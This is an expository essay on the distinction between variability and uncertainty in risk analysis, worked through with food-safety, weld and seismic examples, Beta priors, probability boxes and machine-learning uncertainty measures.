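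EFSA also allows experts to give a range for a probability when they can't agree on one figure. In *A suggestion for the quantification of precise and bounded probability*, Raices Cruz, Troffaes and Sahlin obtain such ranges by running a Bayesian analysis with a set of priors instead of one. They note that a wide range can indicate weak knowledge, but it may only reflect a simpler way of questioning the experts.

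A range is enough for a decision if every value in it leads to the same choice, which is not the case for the retailer's original lot. After 2 positives in 50 packs, the flat prior gives a mean rate of 5.8%, which favours discarding, while the Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior gives 4.9%, which narrowly favours release. Two assessors could therefore reach different decisions from the same data. Testing 30 more packs would make them agree whatever the result, on release if 0 or 1 are positive and on discarding if 2 or more are. The National Research Council describes this ability to resolve conflict as a separate value of information, which the usual calculation for a single decision-maker leaves out.

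### A test on reactor welds

Some engineers hope that labelling an uncertainty aleatory or epistemic won't matter much in practice, because a robust conclusion should hold even if the classification is doubtful. Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson (2012), in *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications*, tested this for the US Department of Energy on a nuclear reactor weld between two different metals. Their model predicts the pressure at which the weld would burst after 60 years of gradual cracking.

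They took twelve uncertain inputs and labelled them in seven ways, from all aleatory to all epistemic, without changing the distributions. In an eighth version, they gave two of the inputs aleatory distributions with uncertain parameters. They ran each version with 3,000 outer draws and 3,000 inner draws for each outer draw, producing nine million burst pressures per version.

When the researchers pooled all nine million results, the eight versions gave nearly identical curves. The first seven had to match, because pooling discards the labels. The versions differed substantially when the researchers averaged the results within each inner loop and compared the averages across the outer loop. A cautious engineer might use the pressure that this average has a 95% chance of exceeding. That pressure differed by more than 30 megapascals (about 300 atmospheres) between versions. Much of the difference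 came from the label on one input, the stress that welding leaves in the metal.

Unwin and colleagues concluded that findings from such models are generally unlikely to hold if the inputs are relabelled, so engineers who keep the distinction need better grounds for classifying inputs. This demonstration was limited to a single component, and it compared possible bases for a decision without attaching costs to any actual choice. It shows that the labels can change an important number, but not how often they would change an engineer's decision.

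The pooled curve is enough to give the chance that one weld will burst at a given pressure. For several welds, the engineer also needs to know whether they all have the same residual stress or each have their own. Measuring a sample of welds could help answer this. But an engineer assessing one existing weld could reasonably call its stress fixed and unknown, while a colleague assessing every weld in the plant could call that stress variable.

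## Whether the line lies in the world or in the model

Two engineers could agree about every measurement of a weld and still disagree about whether its stress is unknown or variable. One of them is probably wrong if the line between variability and uncertainty is a fact about the weld. If engineers instead draw the line when they build a model, neither is wrong, but anyone using their results needs to know where each of them drew it. The four main views on this are realist, subjectivist, pragmatic and relative.

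### The realist view: rates exist whether or not anyone knows them

On the realist view, packs from the chicken plant differ in contamination whether or not a laboratory tests them, and an assessor who learns the plant's rate learns something about the plant. FAO takes this position when it treats variability as a property of the system under study. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) states a stronger version, in which intrinsic randomness makes outcomes unpredictable even to someone with perfect knowledge. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) gives a coin flip as the clearest example of inherent randomness.

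A coin is a poor example of the stronger version, because it obeys ordinary mechanics and a machine that launches it in exactly the same way can make it land the same way each time. Radioactive decay is a better candidate, because quantum theory gives only a probability for when an atom will decay, though some interpretations deny that even this is chance. Food-safety assessors don't have to settle the matter, because they can hold that packs really differ without holding that anything about a pack is undetermined.

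The plant's rate is harder to define. The rate in a finished lot of 1,000 packs is a share that anyone could check by testing them all, but a process that will go on making packs has no complete set to count.

In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) say they believe the long dispute over whether probability means a frequency or a degree of belief comes from using one word for two ideas, and that "both schools are right". They use "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, and "probability" for a person's confidence. They define a scale for confidence by imagining a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Being 63.2% sure that a horse will win means being as sure of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or less.

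A distribution over a rate then has a clear meaning. A person can give a single number for the probability that the next toss of a coin will be heads, but needs a curve to express uncertainty about the percentage of heads in 10,000 tosses. The mean of the curve is the probability for the next toss, but the curve can't be recovered from its mean alone. Kaplan and Garrick call this format "probability of frequency". Applied to accidents, it produces a family of risk curves much like the band from a two-dimensional simulation.

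The weak point is the imaginary repetition. To define how often a turbine trips at one power plant, Kaplan and Garrick imagine running the plant for millions of years. If every detail were the same each year, the same thing would happen every time. The analyst therefore has to let some things change between repetitions, such as the weather and the operators' mistakes, and hold others fixed, such as the turbine's design. The frequency is a definite number only after the analyst has made that choice, which also determines what counts as variability.

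### The subjectivist view: all probability expresses knowledge

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti thought there was only one kind of uncertainty, lack of knowledge. To him, a probability was a person's degree of belief, shown by the bets they would accept. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's lecture applies this view to coin tosses. Under ideal conditions, the Binomial distribution describes a consistent person's beliefs about the number of heads. Calling it "aleatory" helps the analyst organize and explain the model, but doesn't identify another kind of uncertainty.

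The best support for this view comes from an example about betting. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a review of methods for assessing earthquake hazards, points out that a rational person should accept the same bets on a coin before it is flipped as after it has landed unseen. By the usual labels, the uncertainty is all aleatory before the flip and all epistemic afterwards, even though the right bet is the same. The example assumes that nobody can peek, since a person might sensibly refuse to bet after the flip against someone who could have seen the coin.

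In the 1950s, the American subjectivist Leonard Savage raised an objection that applies directly to a Beta distribution over a rate. A person who puts probabilities on probabilities can average them into a single probability and use that to decide, so the second layer achieves nothing. And if they need a second layer because they are unsure of the first, they will need a third because they are unsure of the second, and so on without end.

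Savage's averaging argument works for one pack, whose forecast depends only on the mean of the Beta, but fails for 1,000 packs that share a contamination rate, because that forecast also depends on the Beta's width. On the objection that the layers never end, Kaplan and Garrick discuss a client who asks how confident the analysts are in a risk curve that already expresses their confidence. They consider the question undefined as it stands and restate it as a question about a frequency. The Beta then describes confidence about a fact, the share of packs that are contaminated, so no third layer has to follow.

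A subjectivist can accept most of this reply. The share of contaminated packs among the plant's next million is an observable number, and people can hold beliefs about it. The remaining dispute is whether the rate is anything more than that share. Betting arguments can't settle this, because even if a person's probabilities express limited knowledge, the world may still contain chances that the person doesn't know.

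### De Finetti's theorem

De Finetti also proved a theorem that lets subjectivists use the Beta and Binomial distributions without believing in unknown rates. It starts from a person's judgment that a series of outcomes is exchangeable, meaning that the probability they give to any sequence depends only on how many successes it contains. If an assessor considers 50 packs exchangeable, finding *Listeria* in packs 3 and 17 only is as probable for them as finding it in packs 40 and 41 only.

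Outcomes are exchangeable if their order does not affect the probability of the whole sequence. They need not be independent, since an early positive can make the assessor expect more positives later.

The theorem covers yes-or-no outcomes in a series that could go on forever. If a person judges such a series exchangeable, then for some distribution of p,

P(a particular sequence with k successes in N trials) = average of pᵏ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

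The right-hand side is what someone would calculate if they believed all the trials shared one unknown rate. The distribution of p is also the person's distribution for the long-run share of successes. An assessor who thinks unknown rates are a fiction must therefore still bet as if one existed.

The Beta distribution for p is the assessor's choice and doesn't follow from the theorem. Choosing Beta(a, b) commits the assessor to a particular way of learning from data, in which, after s successes in n trials, the probability of success on the next trial is (a + s)/(a + b + n).

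The theorem can also fail for a finite series. Suppose a lot of 50 packs contains exactly 2 positives and an inspector tests the packs in random order. The results are exchangeable, but the chance that the first two packs are both positive is (2/50) · (1/49), or 0.08%. Averaging p² over any distribution with a mean of 4% gives at least 0.16%, so no distribution of rates can reproduce that chance. When the inspector tests only a small part of a large lot, the discrepancy nearly disappears.

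The judgment of exchangeability can be wrong. In the Danish broiler surveys, the share of positive samples rose from 3% to 44% in two years. Anyone who expected such a rise would consider a sequence with the positives at the end more probable than one with the positives at the start.

The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee quoted de Finetti's result as a theoretical foundation for separating aleatory from epistemic uncertainty. The National Academies panel that reviewed the committee's work considered the result irrelevant to that purpose. An analyst can use it to combine the two into total uncertainty, but not to separate them in practice or decide how to use them in making decisions. The panel's criticism is fair, especially since de Finetti started from a single kind of uncertainty.

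### Pólya's urn: a beta-binomial with no unknown rate

The mathematician George Pólya worked with Florian Eggenberger in the 1920s on a model of contagion that produces the same distribution from a different process. An urn starts with 3 red balls and 49 white balls, and each ball drawn at random is put back with another of the same colour. The chance of red is 3/52 on the first draw. On the second it is 4/53 if the first ball was red and 3/53 if it was white.

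The order of the colours doesn't affect the probability of a sequence. Red then white has probability (3/52) · (49/53), and white then red has probability (49/52) · (3/53), which is the same. In general, if the urn starts with a red and b white balls, any particular sequence of N draws with k reds has probability

[a(a + 1)…(a + k − 1)] · [b(b + 1)…(b + N − k − 1)] / [(a + b)(a + b + 1)…(a + b + N − 1)]

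Each new red adds the next factor to the first bracket, and each new white adds the next factor to the second, regardless of when it is drawn. The factor that each draw adds to the denominator does not depend on the colour. The expression equals B(a + k, b + N − k)/B(a, b), so multiplying it by the number of possible orders, C(N, k), gives exactly the beta-binomial distribution.

This is easy to check with an urn that starts with one red ball and one white ball. The chance of two reds in two draws is (1/2) · (2/3), or one third, and the chance of two whites is the same, which leaves one third for one of each. Drawing a single rate from Beta(1, 1) and using it for two trials also gives a chance of one third each for zero, one and two successes.

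Over 1,000 draws, the urn with 3 red and 49 white balls gives an average of 57.7 reds and a standard deviation of 32.8, the same figures as for the chicken plant with its unknown rate. But a person can know the urn's rule and count its contents before every draw. A realist would therefore attribute all the variance in the number of reds to chance, but only 5% of the variance in the forecast for the plant.

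A plant with a fixed rate drawn from Beta(3, 49) and a plant that works like an urn give the same probability to every possible sequence of results, so no statistical test of the outcomes alone could tell them apart, even with more results. A beta-binomial that fits the data therefore can't prove that the Beta describes uncertainty about a real rate.

The interpretation still matters when somebody changes the process. Suppose that each contaminated pack leaves bacteria on the plant's slicer and each clean pack wipes some away, so that the risk to the next pack follows the urn. If 20 of the first 100 packs are contaminated, the next has a 23/152 chance of contamination, or 15%. An assessor who assumes a fixed but unknown rate gets the same figure. If the staff then fit a clean blade, the risk drops back to 3/52, or 5.8%, if the slicer was behaving like the urn, but stays at 15% if the plant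 has a fixed rate because of its raw chicken. Testing packs after the change can distinguish the two explanations, which no amount of earlier testing could do.

### A temperature logger changes the label

The pragmatic and relative views are more useful to an assessor who has to label an input. Suppose one pack in ten gets warm on its way to the shop. A pack that got warm has a 40% chance of exceeding the legal limit for *Listeria* by its use-by date, and a pack that stayed cold has a 2% chance. The rate over all packs is 5.8%.

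Without temperature records, the assessor would treat the differences between packs as variability. Testing thousands more packs would give a more precise estimate of the 5.8% but wouldn't help identify the bad ones. Recording each pack's temperature would help identify them and would remove 24% of the variance in a single pack's result. FAO and WHO say such records explain part of the variability, whereas *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) treats new predictors as a way to reduce aleatory uncertainty.

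Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen take the pragmatic view that an uncertainty is epistemic only if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model. The label given to uncertainty about the packs can therefore change when cheap temperature loggers go on sale, even though the packs are the same as before. According to ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen say that aleatory uncertainty can "transform" into epistemic uncertainty, and regard the label as the modeller's way of communicating which uncertainties they will try to reduce.

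On the relative view, whether uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic depends on the purpose and detail of the model. The decision analyst Stephen Hora argued in 1996, using an example from hazardous waste, that the same quantity can be aleatory in one study and epistemic in another. Temperature is aleatory for a retailer forecasting next year's deliveries, because it varies from pack to pack, but epistemic for a retailer deciding about one pack that has already arrived, because that pack's temperature history is fixed but unknown. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's lecture makes the same distinction for welds.

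The two views often agree, but they come apart when the model and the available measurements don't match.

| Situation | Pragmatic label | Relative label |
|---|---|---|
| The model ignores temperature, and nobody can record it | Aleatory | Aleatory |
| The model ignores temperature, but loggers are cheap | Epistemic | Aleatory |
| The model includes each pack's unknown temperature, but nobody can record it | Aleatory | Epistemic |
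| The model includes each pack's unknown temperature, and loggers are cheap | Epistemic | Epistemic |

The pragmatic label is better for planning research because it shows what somebody could learn. Oddly, though, it implies that a modeller who has never heard of temperature loggers has less epistemic uncertainty than a better-informed colleague. The relative label avoids this because it depends on what is written in the model, but it makes a crude model appear to contain less ignorance than a detailed one.

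### What earthquake analysts learned from the problem

Earthquake analysts have argued about this for decades because their results affect the design of nuclear plants and dams. The National Academies panel compares two models for a site in the eastern United States. One spreads future earthquakes at random over an area. The other contains an uncertain number of faults, each with an uncertain location, orientation and state of stress. The second has far more epistemic uncertainty, but because little is known about the faults, the average hazard is about the same in both.

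*Classification of Aleatory Variability and Epistemic Uncertainty for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analyses* (Liou and Abrahamson, 2023) answers the charge of arbitrariness by arguing that the labels are unambiguous once the analyst has chosen a model with a certain level of simplification. That is true, but it moves the problem to the choice of model. The panel wants analysts to explain that choice, since equally valid models can lead to different decisions.

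Suppose a shop rejects any pack whose rate has more than a 5% chance of being above 10%. If the assessor treats temperature as variability, every pack has a rate of 5.8% and the shop accepts them all. If the assessor treats each pack's temperature as unknown, each pack has a 10% chance of a 40% rate and the shop rejects them all. The shop's decision therefore depends on how the assessor classifies temperature. A rule based on the average rate would give the same decision either way, because the average is 5.8% in both cases.

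Simple models can also give a false sense of precision. Liou and Abrahamson (2024), in *The Role of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimations in Seismic Safety Decision Making*, warn that the true hazard will generally not lie within the epistemic range of a highly simplified model, although people commonly assume it will. If the assessor ignored temperature and tested 10,000 packs, the 95% interval for the rate would be about 5.3% to 6.3%. This is a good estimate of the average rate over all packs, but no pack has a rate in that interval, because warm packs have a rate of 40% and cold packs 2%.

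The panel cites 1995 work by Veneziano showing that the average alone is enough if the estimate will stay constant over a project's life, but it doesn't conclude that analysts should always rely on it. If new research might change the estimate, the owner has to consider that too, because strengthening a finished building after the estimate rises is expensive, while a fall in the estimate brings only a modest gain. The importance of this depends on how much of the total uncertainty future research might explain, rather than on how much analysts currently label epistemic.

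### The cost of learning

One could go further and rank uncertainties by the cost of resolving them, instead of sorting them into two kinds. A phone call to the haulier might reveal a truck's temperature, and a survey could establish how often trucks get warm. In principle, a complete physical description of the Earth's crust might let someone calculate the date of an earthquake, but nobody could obtain such a description. If learning something would cost more than it is worth, whether it is knowable in principle makes no difference to the decision.

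Suppose discarding a pack costs the retailer $10, and selling one that later exceeds the limit costs $100. Without loggers, the retailer should sell every pack, at an expected cost of $5.80 each. With loggers, the retailer would discard the warm packs and sell the rest, which lowers the expected cost to $2.80. The $3 saving is the value of the temperature information. Temperature is therefore worth learning if a logger costs $1 per pack, but if it costs $5, the retailer can treat temperature as chance even though it is knowable.

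This is a good way to decide what to investigate, but it isn't enough for forecasting. A retailer who will never learn the plant's rate still needs to know whether 1,000 packs share it.

### Why a shared unknown makes the label matter

Like Bier and Lin, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that epistemic uncertainty can make events dependent on each other, and that a modeller who mislabels the uncertainty may miss this dependence. They consider this the more important reason for keeping the distinction, and illustrate the effect with systems of several components and with reliability over time.

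Extending a calculation by Li and colleagues shows the size of the effect. They consider a structure whose strength averages 50 units with a standard deviation of 10, under a load averaging 20 with a standard deviation of 4. Both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions. The structure fails if the load exceeds its strength, and the probability of this is 0.27%. Now suppose the engineers don't know the average strength, and consider 45 and 55 equally likely. The probability of failure is then either 1.01% or 0.06%, with an average of 0.54%.

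Suppose three bridges of this design connect a town to its hospital, and their strengths and loads are independent once the average strength is known. An engineer who treats the failures as independent, each with a probability of 0.54%, calculates about a 1 in 6.5 million chance that all three fail. But because the bridges share the same unknown average strength, the correct chance under these assumptions is about 1 in 1.9 million, more than three times as high.

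Such dependence can also arise without any lack of knowledge. A harsh winter lowers the survival of every sheep in a flock, and each red ball drawn from Pólya's urn makes later reds more probable, even when the observer knows everything about the urn. The label is therefore only a prompt to look for sharing, but a useful one, because an unknown constant usually applies to every item in the model, while a variable quantity may differ for each.

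### Recent proposals in engineering and machine learning

Li and colleagues define the two kinds of uncertainty in realist terms, describing engineers as "looking with imperfect glasses at a random reality". They complain that many still mix the two in reliability calculations, and advise choosing a method to suit the available information and the purpose of the analysis. Some of the methods they compare use ranges or fuzzy sets for the epistemic part, for cases where a single distribution would imply too much knowledge.

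With enough data, engineers may replace an uncertain parameter with the mean of its posterior. How much data is enough depends on the forecast, because uncertainty about the rate matters more as the number of packs grows.

In machine learning, researchers disagree even about what "aleatory" and "epistemic" measure. An article in ICLR Blogposts describes a model that has ruled out all but two possibilities, that an event is certain or that it is impossible. The model's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between the remaining possibilities, but close to zero if it means how many remain. The article also reports tests by Mucsányi and colleagues of twelve methods that split a prediction's uncertainty into the two kinds. The two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so in practice they carried much the same information.

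In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) attribute the confusion to using two words for more than two ideas. Researchers want to describe how uncertain a model is, how much that uncertainty would fall with more data, how accurate the model is and how scattered the data are. Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting with the decision and the loss from each possible error. Uncertainty is then the loss a person expects from the action that looks best to them, and its reducible part is how much they expect that loss to fall after new data.

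For someone predicting a number under squared-error loss, this measure is the variance, and the temperature logger reduces it by 24%. For the retailer, the measure is the expected loss in dollars, which the same logger reduces by 52%, from $5.80 to $2.80 per pack.

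## Whether a Beta distribution can represent ignorance

Someone can accept that variability and ignorance are different and still object to using a Beta distribution for ignorance. An assessor who knows nothing about a plant often starts from the flat prior, Beta(1, 1). This prior gives a 90% chance that more than one pack in ten is contaminated, which is a strong claim to make without evidence. Beta(1/2, 1/2) gives an 80% chance. Every Beta distribution assigns a definite probability to every range of contamination rates, so none can represent having no opinion about the rate.

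### Ferson's objection

The risk analyst Scott Ferson has argued since the 1990s that a single probability distribution treats ignorance as if it were variability. In *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability* (1996), Ferson and Ginzburg propose using probability theory for variability and interval analysis for ignorance. Interval analysis carries only the lowest and highest possible values through a calculation.

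Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, asks what an analyst can conclude about the product of two numbers, knowing only that one lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5. By interval analysis, the product lies between 0.06 and 0.2. Ferson put the problem to a mailing list of risk analysts, and about two-thirds of the 55 who replied gave this answer. Almost a third preferred a probabilistic method, mostly with a uniform distribution for each number. If the numbers are uniform and independent, the product has only a 6% chance of exceeding 0.17. The problem gives no basis for such a low figure, because both numbers could be near the top of their ranges.

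In another of Ferson's problems, one quantity really varies, following a lognormal distribution (a skewed curve for positive quantities) with a median of 5 and a coefficient of variation of 0.2. The analyst multiplies it by a number known only to lie between 0.2 and 0.3, and wants to know how often the result is below 1. A simulation with a uniform distribution for the unknown number gives about 15%, but the true frequency is 50% if the number is 0.2 and 2% if it is 0.3.

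Unlike a single loop, a two-loop simulation would show the range from 2% to 50%. It would also assign a probability to each part of that range. Ferson and Ginzburg object that second-order simulation often requires unjustified assumptions of this kind.

The false precision grows with the number of unknown quantities. Suppose an assessor has no data on 100 factories and gives each one its own flat prior. The average rate across the factories then has a 95% interval from 44% to 56%. Ferson (2014) asks of a similar result in *Uncertainty*, a set of slides for a US biosecurity advisory board, "Where does this surety come from?" Here it comes from treating the factories' rates as independent. If all the factories shared one unknown rate, the interval would run from 2.5% to 97.5%. A Bayesian can therefore answer this part of the objection with a hierarchical model.

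### Probability boxes

Ferson's alternative to a single distribution is a probability box, or p-box, a pair of cumulative curves that enclose every distribution the assessor considers possible. An ordinary distribution is a p-box whose two curves coincide, and an interval is a rectangular p-box. When a p-box describes a quantity that varies, the slope of its sides shows the variability and the gap between them shows the ignorance. It looks like the band of curves from a two-dimensional simulation, but no part of the box is more probable than another. *Constructing probability boxes and Dempster-Shafer structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) summarizes the common ways of building one.

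For an unknown rate, an assessor can build a p-box from a set of Beta priors. The statistician Peter Walley proposed the set

Beta(wt, w(1 − t)), for every t between 0 and 1

where t is the prior mean and w is the number of notional tests that the prior is worth. With w = 1, finding 0 positives in 30 packs turns each prior into Beta(t, 31 − t), which has a mean of t/31. The posterior mean therefore lies between 0 and 3.2%. As t approaches 0, nearly all the probability gathers at a rate of zero. As t approaches 1, the posterior approaches Beta(1, 30), which has a 95% upper limit of 9.5%. These two extremes are the sides of the box.

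| Probability, after 0 in 30, that | Lowest in the set | Flat prior | Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior | Highest in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is below 1% | 26% | 27% | 56% | 100% |
| The rate is below 5% | 79% | 80% | 92% | 100% |
| The rate is below 10% | 96% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| The next 1,000 packs are all clean | 3% | 3% | 17% | 100% |

After 30 clean packs, every prior in the set gives at least a 96% chance that the rate is below 10%, so an assessor who needs only that conclusion does not have to choose among them. The probability that the rate is below 1% depends almost entirely on the prior. It is 27% under the flat prior but can be as high as 100% under others, which an assessor who saw only the flat prior's result would not know.

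Before any tests, the mean rate can be anywhere from 0 to 100%, so the set can represent having no opinion. After n tests, the posterior means span a range of w/(n + w), which is 3.2 percentage points for 30 packs and 0.3 for 300.

But the assessor still has to choose w. With w = 2, the mean after 30 clean packs can be as high as 6.3%, and the highest 95% upper limit in the set rises to 14.4%. If the assessor tries to avoid the choice by including Beta priors of every weight, the posterior mean can be anywhere between 0 and 100% however many packs the laboratory tests, because some prior in the set will always be heavy enough to outweigh the data. The set therefore has to exclude some priors before anyone can learn from the data.

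### The Bayesian reply

Ferson acknowledges that the argument depends on a frequentist view of probability, which most theorists have abandoned. A subjectivist uses a flat prior to decide how to bet, without claiming anything about how often plants have each rate, and a person who has to act must choose some bet.

The retailer's lot illustrates this reply. After 2 positives in 50 packs, Walley's set with w = 1 gives a mean rate anywhere from 3.9% to 5.9%. That range includes the break-even rate of 5%, so the set doesn't determine the retailer's decision. The retailer needs another rule, such as assuming the worst. Under that rule, it would act exactly as if it held the most pessimistic prior in the set.

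Ferson answers that an analyst's personal beliefs have no place in public regulation, where they would produce "a formal calculation of suspicions". That is a reasonable worry about priors that nobody can check, but the choice of w is also a judgment, as are the ends of most intervals. Ferson also admits that interval analysis has a drawback, describing it as "saying less than you know" and probability theory as saying more.

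The two sides came closer in an email discussion after a talk by Kaizer (2020), *Defining Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*. Ferson conceded that distributions can describe the uncertainty from small samples if analysts make them into "c-boxes", which are p-boxes whose sides give confidence limits. For 0 positives in 30, the c-box is the same as Walley's set with w = 1, and 9.5% is the standard 95% upper confidence limit. Ullrika Sahlin, a co-author of the earlier work on bounded probability, proposed using subjective probability for epistemic uncertainty and making it imprecise to reflect any caveats about the assessment.

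For an unbiased random sample of packs, the remaining disagreement is mainly about how much to widen a Beta posterior. Ferson's larger concern in the discussion was bias of unknown size and direction, which no sample from the same laboratory would reveal.

### When a band does not show uncertainty

Two-loop simulations also produce bounds, and *these* can mislead for a different reason. *On the separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* (2016), from the University of Waterloo in Canada, argues that nested simulation may lead analysts to misinterpret the bounds on a probability. The group's own summary, University of Waterloo's *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments*, uses the example of a pipe. A crack starts after a random time and then grows through the wall at a random rate:

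time to leak = time until the crack starts + wall thickness / growth rate

The group simulated this with 100 outer and 100 inner trials, first putting the starting time in the outer loop and then the growth rate. The average probability of a leak was the same both times, but the upper and lower bounds were very different.

A smaller invented case shows why. Suppose the crack starts after 10 or 40 years and takes 5 or 20 years to grow through the wall, with even odds for each. The chance of a leak within 35 years is 50%.

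| Input in the outer loop | Chance of a leak for each outer draw | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Starting time | 100% if the crack starts after 10 years, 0% if after 40 | 0% to 100% |
| Growth time | 50% if growth takes 5 years, 50% if it takes 20 | 50% to 50% |

The Waterloo group calls this a first-order problem because the analyst knows both distributions exactly. The probability of a leak is then a fixed number, and the band shows only how sensitive the result is to whichever input is in the outer loop. In a second-order problem, the parameters of the distributions are uncertain, so the probability is uncertain too, and the group considers nested simulation suitable.

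By this test, the band for the chicken plant is legitimate, because Beta(3, 49) describes an uncertain parameter of the Binomial. The band would be misleading if the Beta described known differences between batches. The group's rule is less convincing for one existing pipe, whose crack may grow at a fixed but unknown rate. The band would then show how much an inspection could change the estimated chance of a leak.

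### Three answers to "how much is epistemic?"

An assessor who accepts a Beta distribution still has to choose how to measure the epistemic part of the spread. For one trial with a Beta(1, 1) rate, the variance of the outcome is 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4 and the variance of the rate is 1/12. Measured by variance, the epistemic share is therefore (1/12)/(1/4), or 33%.

Many machine-learning researchers use Shannon entropy instead. It measures how unpredictable an outcome is, from 0 bits for a certain outcome to 1 bit for a fair coin:

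H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With a mean rate of one half, the total entropy is 1 bit. The aleatoric part is the entropy that would remain, on average, if the forecaster knew the rate. Since the integral of p ln p from 0 to 1 is −1/4, and the two terms of H(p) contribute equally,

average of H(p) = 2 · (1/4) / ln 2 = 0.72 bits

The remaining 0.28 bits, or 28% of the total, is the epistemic part, called the mutual information between the rate and the outcome.

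Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, show that each way of penalizing wrong forecasts divides uncertainty into aleatory and epistemic parts differently. The logarithmic penalty gives entropy, and the squared penalty gives the variance shares. A third penalty counts only whether the forecaster picked the right outcome. If the rate p has a Beta(1, 1) distribution, a forecaster who doesn't know p is wrong half the time. One who knows p is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller, which averages one quarter, so half of the expected error is epistemic by this measure.

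| Distribution of the rate, one trial | Variance | Entropy | Right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| Beta(3, 49) | 1.9% | 4.1% | Almost 0% |
| Exactly 0 or exactly 1, even odds | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The order of the measures changes between the first two rows. For the chicken plant, the right-or-wrong measure gives a value near zero because "clean" is the best guess for the next pack at any plausible contamination rate. An epistemic percentage therefore depends on the penalty as well as on the number of trials. In experiments on three machine-learning tasks, Hofman and colleagues found that no single measure was best for all three.

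### Two possible rates or all of them

The last row of the table is the most disputed. Suppose a tank of milk is equally likely to be wholly contaminated or wholly clean, so the contamination rate among its cartons is either 1 or 0. By the entropy measure, the epistemic uncertainty is 1 bit, compared with 0.28 bits for a flat distribution over all rates.

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that this order should be reversed. Epistemic uncertainty, in their view, should be greatest for the flat distribution, which people commonly use for complete ignorance, because someone who has narrowed the rate to two values already knows a lot. The variance measure also fails their requirement, since the rate's variance is 1/4 for the tank and 1/12 for the flat distribution.

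They also make a point close to Ferson's. If a flat distribution stands for complete ignorance, the learner can say only that the true aleatoric uncertainty is between 0 and 1 bit. Someone who knew that all rates were equally common would know more, but the calculation gives 0.72 bits for both people.

The entropy measure is still useful for showing how much knowing the rate would help in predicting the next carton. For the tank, knowing the rate would make the prediction certain. But the measure is a poor guide to how hard the rate is to learn. A perfect test of one carton would reveal the tank's rate, while with a flat prior, one test only moves the mean from 50% to 33% or 67%.

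Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, use the same two-value case to show that definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. The ICLR Blogposts article contrasted two definitions, one based on how much the remaining possibilities disagree and the other on how many remain. *Position* also describes a third, distance from the training data, which makes the answer depend on how much similar data the model was trained on.

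The paper by Kirchhof and colleagues is mainly about language-model agents. A user's vague question can look like irreducible uncertainty until the agent asks what the user meant, and the paper concludes that the division into aleatory and epistemic uncertainty doesn't suit such conversations. That conclusion doesn't apply to a Beta posterior, but the conflict over definitions does, because the example needs only one unknown rate.

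Some researchers represent epistemic uncertainty with a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions. *probly* (2026) describes credal sets as an alternative to second-order distributions, which remain the most prominent representation in machine learning. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) notes that for a yes-or-no outcome, the set reduces to an interval for the rate. One measure of its epistemic uncertainty is the highest entropy in the interval minus the lowest. By this measure, an interval from 0 to 1 has the maximum of 1 bit, as Wimmer and colleagues would want for complete ignorance. The interval from 0 to 3.2% after 30 clean packs has 0.21 bits.

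A convex set that contains 0 and 1 must also contain every rate between them, so the milk tank gets the same interval as complete ignorance. The assessor knows that the contamination rate can't be one half, but the interval includes that value anyway.

### What estimates of epistemic uncertainty leave out

The 0.28 bits for a flat prior is an average over the rates that the forecaster considers possible. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* points out that this average can be a poor estimate of how much the entropy would fall with unlimited data. The entropy would end where it started, at 1 bit, if the true rate were 50%, but would fall by 0.71 bits if the true rate were 5%. The researchers tested the estimate with a Beta prior and simulated samples of 1 to 1,000 outcomes from a true rate of 50%, and found that the error shrank as the samples grew.

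This result applies to a plain Beta posterior, and to variances as well as entropy. For the chicken plant's next 1,000 packs, the variance due to chance averages 53 over Beta(3, 49), but it is 9.9 if the true rate is 1%.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue more broadly in *Position* that current methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete. One of their examples is a deep ensemble, a group of neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Researchers use the disagreement between the networks to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

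They trained ten such networks on artificial data, where they knew the true curve and the true noise. Where the curve was hard to learn, the networks made similar wrong predictions. The ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty was therefore low, and the misfit was counted as noise in the data, although there was almost none. They also trained networks on 20 fresh samples of data. Predictions varied more than the original ensemble had indicated, because its networks were all trained on the same sample. They advise treating ensemble estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds.

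Jiménez and colleagues list five sources of epistemic uncertainty, and a Beta posterior handles them differently from a neural network.

| Source | The chicken plant's Beta posterior |
|---|---|
| Which data happened to be in the sample | Included, and the main thing that Beta(3, 49) measures |
| Random choices during training | Does not arise, because the formula always gives the same posterior |
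| Bias in the estimation method | Not visible in the posterior. At a true rate of 4%, estimates from 50 packs with a flat prior average 5.8% |
| A model that cannot match reality | Left out, for example if packs contaminate one another |
| New cases unlike the old ones | Left out, for example if the plant changes its supplier |

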